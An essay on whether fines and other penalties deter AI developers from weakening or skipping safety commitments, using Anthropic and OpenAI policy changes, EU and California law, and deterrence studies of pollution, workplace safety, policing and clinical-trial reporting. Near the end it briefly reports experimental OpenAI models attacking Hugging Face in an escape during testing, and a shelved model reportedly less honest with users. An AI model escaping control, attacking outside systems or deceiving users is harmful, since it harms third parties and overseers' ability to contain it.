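Anthropic's history also suggests that companies tend to loosen promises that are about to take effect. Anthropic missed its three-month testing deadline by three days and then extended the interval to six months. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter security standard, it narrowed the insider threats that the standard covered. That month, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company might also have abandoned an early promise about its next safety level. Anthropic had discussed the change in a marked-up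 copy of the policy but not highlighted it on the web page listing the policy's versions.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said it was becoming hard to rule out that its models could fully automate the work of a junior researcher. Crossing that threshold would have required the company to argue in detail that it had reduced the risks of misalignment to acceptable levels. Two weeks later, its new policy removed the threshold.

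Some of these changes had sensible reasons. Anthropic said the longer testing interval would prevent rushed work, and it was already publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models without waiting for them to cross the threshold. But a company can judge what a promise will require much better when the deadline is near, which is also when it has the strongest reason to change the promise. A fine adds to the pressure a company already faces to do so.

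The promise to pause may also have distorted Anthropic's risk assessments. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report the company's argument that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because this could trigger a costly pause. A penalty that a company imposes on itself can encourage it to play down bad news, just as a regulator's fine can.

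Williams and Freund, who work on AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, at first disliked the new policy but came to see it more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and preferred honesty about its limits to a promise it would not keep. They still worried that other companies would copy the weaker promises without adding similar reports. The old promise had some value even if Anthropic might have broken it, because breaking it would have drawn scrutiny from the public and possibly from regulators.

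### Clauses about careless rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception to its safety promises that lets it relax safeguards if rivals are careless. A developer that uses such an exception has not broken its promise, so a penalty for breaking it, however large, would not apply.

Anthropic's original 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its own safeguards only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer coming close to causing a global catastrophe. From October 2024, the policy allowed this if a rival had crossed, or was about to cross, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic argued that it would then add little to the risk. It promised that if it did loosen its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

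Fortune reported that OpenAI's clause could apply even to a model with "critical" risk, and contrasted this with the company's earlier limit of "medium". The contrast makes the change look somewhat larger than it was, because the earlier limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. The new part was using a rival's release as a justification.

Stelling and colleagues warn that if developers measure risk against their competitors, they could all weaken their standards. Any single release may still add little risk when other dangerous models already exist.

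In its 2026 policy, Anthropic starts from a lower level of safeguards and promises to do more if its rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. It will also make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if the cost is comparable. This could help developers raise their standards together, but Anthropic's stricter promises no longer put pressure on a rival to raise its safeguards first.

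OpenAI's legal document has no clause about rivals, so OpenAI could not cite an explicit exception if a competitor released a dangerous model. It could still argue that the remaining risk was "acceptable", a word that can be interpreted broadly.

### What the law can do about weaker promises

Legislators have at least four ways to limit these responses, and California and the EU already use most of them.

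| Safeguard | California's SB 53 | EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum content | Ten subjects, but the company chooses its tests and limits | Legal duties that a company can't edit, and a voluntary code with more detailed requirements |
| Notice and reasons for changes | Within 30 days after a material change | The code requires a record of what changed and why |
| Help for whistleblowers | Protection for staff who assess or manage critical safety risks, but not for contractors | A reporting channel at the AI Office |
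| Heavier penalties for concealment than for lateness | No, the maximum is the same | No, a misleading answer has the same maximum as a breach of the main duties |

A legal minimum stops a company from promising nothing. OpenAI's framework covers manipulation again, which shows that a minimum can work, at least for which subjects a framework covers. But companies may treat the minimum as all they need to do. METR (2025) wrote a template framework based mainly on the EU code and partly on SB 53, and warned that it did not believe the template reduced risks to acceptable levels. To get precise promises, legislators would have to require companies to name each test, its due date and the evidence that will show they ran it.

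Developers can't weaken a promise quietly as easily if they have to announce the change and explain it. Anthropic already goes further than SB 53 by promising to publish changes no later than the day they take effect. Legislators could require notice before a change and keep the old promise in force for any model already in testing. A developer then could not drop a test just before a launch. But it would need a quick way to replace a test that turned out to be flawed, or the rule would make it waste time running that test.

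Whistleblower protection is the main defence against hidden failures, and it also helps when promises are vague. SB 53 protects employees who report violations and those who report specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risk, as Anthropic noted when it endorsed the bill. An employee can therefore report a dangerous model without having to prove that the company broke its framework.

The penalty for concealment needs to be heavy enough that developers don't expect to save money by hiding missed safety work. Suppose a developer has skipped a test and would be fined $1 million if it admitted this. If it lies, the state has a 20% chance of finding out and fining it $1 million for the skipped test and another $1 million for the lie. The expected fine for lying is $400,000, so the developer can expect to save $600,000 by hiding the failure.

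The fine for the lie would have to exceed $4 million for honesty to be cheaper. A discount for developers that report themselves would lower that threshold. The heavier fine should apply only to deliberate concealment, because a company that could also receive it for an honest mistake would have another reason to publish as little as possible.

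## How the deterrent effect changes over time

Executives have to guess p, the chance of a penalty, from what they have seen regulators do. An unchanged law can therefore deter a developer strongly one year and hardly at all a few years later.

Suppose the European Commission fines a developer for skipping a test. If that developer runs its tests from then on, that is specific deterrence, which acts on the company that was fined. If rivals read about the case and run their tests too, that is general deterrence. If they all keep testing after the Commission has moved its investigators to other work, that is residual deterrence.

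The table follows an imaginary executive while a penalty is in force. She starts as if she had seen ten breaches and two fines, then adds each new case she hears about. The fine is $500 million, and her company would gain $100 million by skipping a test.

| Stage | What the executive hears about | Her estimate of p | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | A new law, but no cases | 2 in 10, or 0.20 | $100 million |
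| First enforcement | One breach, which the regulator fines | 3 in 11, or 0.27 | $136 million |
| Routine use | Ten more breaches, four of which the regulator fines | 7 in 21, or 0.33 | $167 million |
| Neglect | Twenty more breaches and no fines | 7 in 41, or 0.17 | $85 million |

By the last row, skipping the test is again in a developer's interest, although the regulator has fined five companies. A real executive would probably give recent cases more weight than old ones, so a lapse in enforcement would weaken deterrence sooner. A developer that skips a test and goes unpunished will also lower its estimate of p faster than its rivals, who don't know about the skipped test.

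When a penalty is announced, companies have only the text of the law and their impression of the regulator to go on. That can be enough to change some behaviour. Five leading developers published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in 2026. But the frameworks are weak evidence that the developers also ran more tests, because a regulator can check a framework by reading it.

### What one fine taught other paper mills

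Some of the best evidence on how companies learn from a fine comes from research on water pollution. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied 217 large US pulp and paper mills, which had to report their discharges every month. Between 1988 and 1996, regulators imposed only 24 fines for 423 violations, and the average fine was $48,000.

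The researchers estimated how often mills in a state would have broken their limits without each fine, allowing for inspections, mill size and past emissions. One extra fine reduced the chance of a violation across the state by about 64% in the following year. The estimated reduction for the year after that was 27%, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Nearly all of this was general deterrence. Including the extra effect on the fined mill raised the first-year reduction only from 64% to 67%. Earlier studies looked only at the punished plant, so they would have missed the benefit at the others.

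Formal orders and notices that cost the mill no money had no detectable effect. Whether the regulator issued a fine mattered more than the fine's size, since a 10% larger fine reduced violations by only about 1% more. The mills seem to have learned mainly that their regulator was willing to issue fines.

This is encouraging for AI, because there are few leading developers and all of them would hear about a fine within hours. But the mills reported each violation to the regulator themselves every month, so the only doubt was whether the regulator would act. A fine on an AI developer would show that a regulator is willing to act, but not that it can find a skipped test that nobody has reported.

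Obeying the rules was probably cheap for a mill, since a $48,000 fine would otherwise have mattered less. A first fine under California's SB 53 might well persuade developers to publish their reports on time, which costs them little. It would be much less likely to make them run a four-week test that delays a launch.

### Workplace penalties that lost their effect

Penalties can also lose their effect while a regulator is still using them. *The Declining Effects of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries, 1979–1998* (Gray and Mendeloff, 2005) measured how injuries changed at US factories after OSHA, the workplace-safety agency, inspected and penalized them.

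| Period | Reduction in injuries that cost working days |
|---|---|
| 1979–85 | 19% |
| 1987–91 | 11% |
| 1992–98 | 1%, not distinguishable from zero |

*The Declining Effects of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries* (Gray and Mendeloff, 2002), an earlier version, put the first two figures at 15% and 8%. The researchers had data on about 6,800 to 14,400 factories in each period. They tracked yearly changes in each factory's injuries in the year of an inspection and the three years after, allowing for changes in staff and working hours.

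None of the explanations tested accounts for the whole decline. Penalties had less effect at very large factories, but the effect also shrank at smaller ones. Employers increasingly gave injured workers lighter duties instead of sending them home, and penalties had never reduced the injuries that led to lighter duties. This change could account for about a third of the decline, though nobody knows why penalties didn't prevent those injuries. Rising insurance costs may also have made employers more careful, so that penalties had less effect.

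The study measures only specific deterrence, which is the effect of a penalty on the factory that receives it. If the threat of a fine had made every factory safer, punished factories would no longer have improved more than the rest, and the measured effect would have shrunk even though the penalties were working. Gray and Mendeloff found weak signs that penalties had larger effects in industries OSHA inspected more often, which counts against this explanation. Injury rates in manufacturing fell by about 25% during the 1990s, so factories did not become more dangerous as the measured effect of penalties faded.

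The decline was not permanent everywhere, either. In Pennsylvania between 1998 and 2005, inspections with penalties reduced injuries at factories by an average of 19% to 24% a year for two years. They had no such effect at workplaces with more than 250 employees. Routine penalties can evidently keep working, but large employers have been the hardest to influence, and the leading AI developers are large.

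### Short crackdowns

Police crackdowns show the same rise and fall over a shorter time. In 1990 the criminologist Lawrence Sherman reviewed 18 case studies of sudden increases in police presence, punishments or threats of arrest. Fifteen showed an initial deterrent effect. In most of the long crackdowns that worked at first, the effect soon began to fade, sometimes while the extra police were still there.

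Police may ease off after a crackdown, or offenders may gradually learn that they are less likely to be caught than they had feared. In the second case, the crackdown first raises their estimate of p, from the earlier table, above its true value, and experience then brings it back down.

The same delay in learning can help the police after a crackdown ends. All five cases for which Sherman had data from after the crackdown showed residual deterrence, and in two it lasted longer than the crackdown itself. He suggested that police might get more from limited resources by keeping crackdowns short and moving them from one target to another.

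In *The Benefits and Consequences of Police Crackdowns*, a guide for the US Justice Department, Scott (2003) passes on similar advice from several researchers, who also recommend resuming crackdowns at unpredictable times. Follow-up crackdowns can usually be less intense than the original. Scott adds that a small increase in routine police work is unlikely to achieve much, because offenders have to notice that their risk has changed.

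An AI regulator with few investigators could copy this by examining every test log behind one release, then moving to another developer without announcing which one. A developer that had hired testers and automated its tests to prepare for an audit would pay less to run the next test, which might prolong the residual effect. But leading AI developers are far fewer than potential burglars, and their lawyers would soon notice if the audits stopped. Five case studies of police work are also weak evidence of how a company would behave.

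### The deadline for clinical trial results

The closest parallel to a missed safety deliverable is the US duty to report the results of clinical trials. For most trials of drugs and medical devices beyond the earliest stage, the sponsor, usually a company, university or government agency, must submit results to the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of taking the last main measurement. The duty specifies the work and the date, and anyone can check whether the results are there, so it ought to be among the easiest deadlines to enforce.

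According to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, the US Food and Drug Administration can impose a fine of up to $10,000 for all the violations it deals with in one proceeding. It can add up to $10,000 for each day a violation continues after the agency has notified the sponsor. Inflation adjustments had raised the daily maximum to $12,103 by 2019.

In 2007, Congress passed a law requiring sponsors to report clinical trial results, but officials took until 2017 to bring in a rule clarifying which trials it covered. The first results under that rule were due in January 2018. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) found 4,209 trials with results due in the full registry as of September 2019. Sponsors had reported results for 40.9% of them on time and 63.8% in total, whether on time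 or late.

The researchers estimated that strict enforcement could have brought in over $4 billion in fines by then, but they knew of none that the FDA had imposed. The share of trials reported on time had stopped improving in July 2018, only six months after the first deadline.

The deadline still had some effect. Many sponsors submitted their results shortly before it, and a 2015 study had found that only 13.4% of trials reported within a year. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because that study included some trials the law did not cover, but a clearer rule may have helped even without fines. Once a deadline had passed, it seemed to influence companies less. Their odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities and other non-government sponsors, but their overdue trials were more likely than other sponsors' to stay unreported.

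The FDA has since done more to remind sponsors of the duty, but it still doesn't appear to have fined anyone. It first issued a formal notice of noncompliance in 2021. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on notices and penalties listed eight notices by July 2026, none with a fine. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the agency also refused a petition to impose fines but agreed to publish its preliminary warnings.

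In March 2026 the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials. FDA (2026) found that 29.6% of trials very likely to fall under the law had no reported results. This is lower than the 36.2% in DeVito and colleagues' data, but the two analyses selected trials differently, so the gap may not reflect a real improvement. The FDA sent noncompliance letters to two more companies in October (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

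People disagree about why sponsors miss the deadline. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of hiding unfavourable results. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026), a post on an FDA law blog, argues that most failures come from staff turnover, missed dates and confusion over who is responsible. If that is right, few sponsors are weighing a fine against what they gain by missing the deadline, and a reminder may work almost as well as a fine. But a company that expected to pay $12,000 a day would be more likely to put someone in charge of the deadline.

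The law's design also weakens the deterrent. The daily charge starts only after the FDA has notified a sponsor, and the agency generally seeks a fine only if the sponsor has still not acted 30 days after a formal notice. A sponsor can ignore the deadline, wait for a notice that will probably never come, and usually avoid a fine by acting within 30 days if one arrives. An AI law with the same grace period would not deter developers from skipping a test, because they could launch early, keep the profit and run the test once they were notified.

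DeVito and colleagues' figures probably understate how often leading AI developers would publish on time without fines. Sponsors with the most registered trials did far better than those with the fewest, and the developers that SB 53 covers most fully are large companies with few reports to publish. Clinical trials offer a more worrying precedent for internal tests. A regulator went eight years without fining anyone for missing a public deadline, so there is little reason to expect regulators to pursue breaches they must first discover.

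### The first months of EU enforcement

The European Commission could start fining AI developers on 2 August 2026. Chloé Touzet, policy lead at SaferAI, predicted that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably "set the tone for years" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). SaferAI, which also grades developers' safety frameworks, had joined other groups in urging the Commission to use its powers confidently, so her prediction also supported a policy her organisation was advocating.

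The period she described ends in early February 2027, and there was no known fine by early December.

The research offers stronger evidence that a slow start does harm than that a fast start helps. Years after the first trial results were due, the FDA still had not fined any sponsors. But when a paper mill was fined, the effect on neighbouring mills appeared to shrink by more than half in the second year, so one early fine in Europe would probably not keep influencing AI developers for years unless others followed.

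The size of the first fine would also matter. A developer that fears losing 3% of its revenue might be relieved to see a rival pay €15 million, much as the parents in Haifa learned that picking up their children late from day care would cost them only 10 shekels. The Commission might do better to wait a few months for a strong case than to rush out a small fine. But if it waits for a perfect case, developers will release several more models in the meantime.

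Developers can also judge the Commission by how many staff it has. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 employees, including 34 on the regulation and compliance team and 38 on the AI safety team. The Commission has proposed adding 38 more staff, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Touzet wants the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models rather than wait for a major incident. That would raise p for those companies even without new staff.

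Politics makes the Commission's intentions harder to judge. When it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. Developers could conclude that the Commission is willing to fine a powerful US company, or that it will find the next fine harder to impose.

### Fixed fines and growing companies

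A fixed fine matters less to a company as the company grows. For the hypothetical developer with revenue of $30 billion, SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million equals about 18 minutes of revenue. If revenue doubled every year for three years, the same fine would equal about two minutes of revenue. The gain from launching four weeks early would grow from $100 million to $800 million if it stayed in proportion to revenue.

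A maximum penalty set as a share of revenue, like the EU's, rises automatically as a company grows. Inflation adjustments to a fixed maximum, like those for clinical trial penalties, would hardly help, because AI companies can grow much faster than prices rise. Legislators could raise a fixed maximum every few years, but each increase would need a new political fight.

### Slow cases

A fine that arrives years later is also worth less to a company today. The maximum EU fine had an expected cost of $180 million for the hypothetical developer. If the developer can earn 20% a year on its money, then paying that sum after five years is equivalent to paying

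$180 million ÷ 1.2⁵ ≈ $72 million

today. The fine was large enough to outweigh the $100 million gain if the developer had to pay immediately, but after a five-year case it no longer is. At this rate, the fine stops deterring the developer once the delay exceeds about three years and three months.

The result depends on the discount rate, the yearly return the company could earn elsewhere. At 8%, the same fine paid after five years would be worth $123 million today and would still deter. A fast-growing startup probably has a higher discount rate than an established company like Google, so slow courts are likely to weaken deterrence most for younger developers.

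A court could remove the advantage of paying a fine later by charging interest from the date of the breach at the developer's own discount rate. Revenue growth could also offset the delay. If the EU's maximum fine depended on revenue in the year before the decision, and the developer's revenue grew by 20% a year, the maximum would rise as fast as a 20% discount rate reduced its present value. A performance bond avoids the problem because the developer hands over the money before launch.

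Delay weakens general deterrence as well. In Shimshack and Ward's data, fines came an average of just over five months after the violation. If an AI case takes five years, a rival that releases a model every six months will make ten launch decisions before it learns the outcome.

### A developer that expects to win the race

A developer may also believe that launching early could give it a lead so large that its rivals can't catch up. It might then expect to be rich enough to pay any fine easily, or so important to governments that they would hesitate to punish it.

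Suppose an executive thinks there is a 50% chance of this and that a fine would not matter if it happened. The expected penalty then falls from $180 million to $90 million, which is less than the $100 million gain. If the penalty is also delayed by five years, a 20% annual discount rate reduces it to $36 million. The gain would be much larger if it included a chance of winning the whole race.

It is unclear how many executives think this way, and some may be wrong about their prospects. A strong belief in future AI could also make them more careful, because they would take its dangers more seriously. Anthropic, for example, held back its Mythos models for months. But if a developer expects to escape later penalties, a larger fine will do little to change its behaviour, while a rule that stops the release until the test is complete would still work.

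### How long a bad reputation lasts

Customers can react to a broken promise much faster than a court, but they may also forget it sooner. BP's sales were down for some weeks after its oil spill. Studies of share prices can't show how long such damage usually lasts, because a fall in the price reflects the total loss investors expect, whether customers stay away for a month or ten years.

Nobody appears to have measured how the deterrent effect changes over time for an AI developer. Customers' anger probably fades quickly, because they have a reason to come back whenever the company releases a better model, which can happen several times a year. Losing senior researchers could hurt for longer, because the company can't replace their experience with its next release. Watchdogs that regularly publish new grades may also keep an old breach in the public's mind, but only if they still count it.

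### The events of 2026

OpenAI's experience in 2026 looks at first like a penalty threat gaining force:

- In February, the Midas Project made its allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex, and no known penalty followed.
- In July, experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face.
- In August, 15 state attorneys general threatened OpenAI with "decisive action", and California announced a formal investigation.
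- In September, news came out that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.
- In November, California sued over the July attack.

OpenAI may have been careless partly because nobody punished it, and become careful partly because the states began to investigate, but the order of events doesn't establish this. Nobody knows whether OpenAI would have released Astra after the accident if the states had not investigated.

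Several other things changed in the same few weeks. The attack itself showed OpenAI's staff that their safeguards were weak, and it embarrassed the company in front of its customers. On 2 August, the EU gained the power to impose fines. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold back Astra, which was reportedly less honest with users than its predecessor.

The lawsuit came after OpenAI shelved the model, so only the prospect of a suit could have influenced that decision. At the paper mills, official action without a fine had no detectable effect, though a threat from 15 states may deter a company more than a routine notice deters a mill.

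OpenAI may have learned from the lack of a penalty after February that it could neglect its safeguards, but there is no public evidence that its executives considered penalties when they set up the tests that went wrong in July.

The attorneys general may also have unintentionally discouraged safety testing, since developers may test less if running a test brings more legal trouble than skipping it. In their letter, which the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) published, they asked OpenAI to stop internal evaluations that prompt its models to carry out advanced attacks until it could show that it could run them responsibly. The request was a reasonable response to an escape, but developers also use such evaluations to find out whether a model is dangerous, as their safety frameworks promise.

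Better evidence may come from OpenAI's records. The attorneys general told the company to preserve any complaints or recommendations about extra safeguards for its tests, and California's lawsuit could bring later discussions into court. Those documents might show whether anyone mentioned a penalty when OpenAI decided to hold back Astra.
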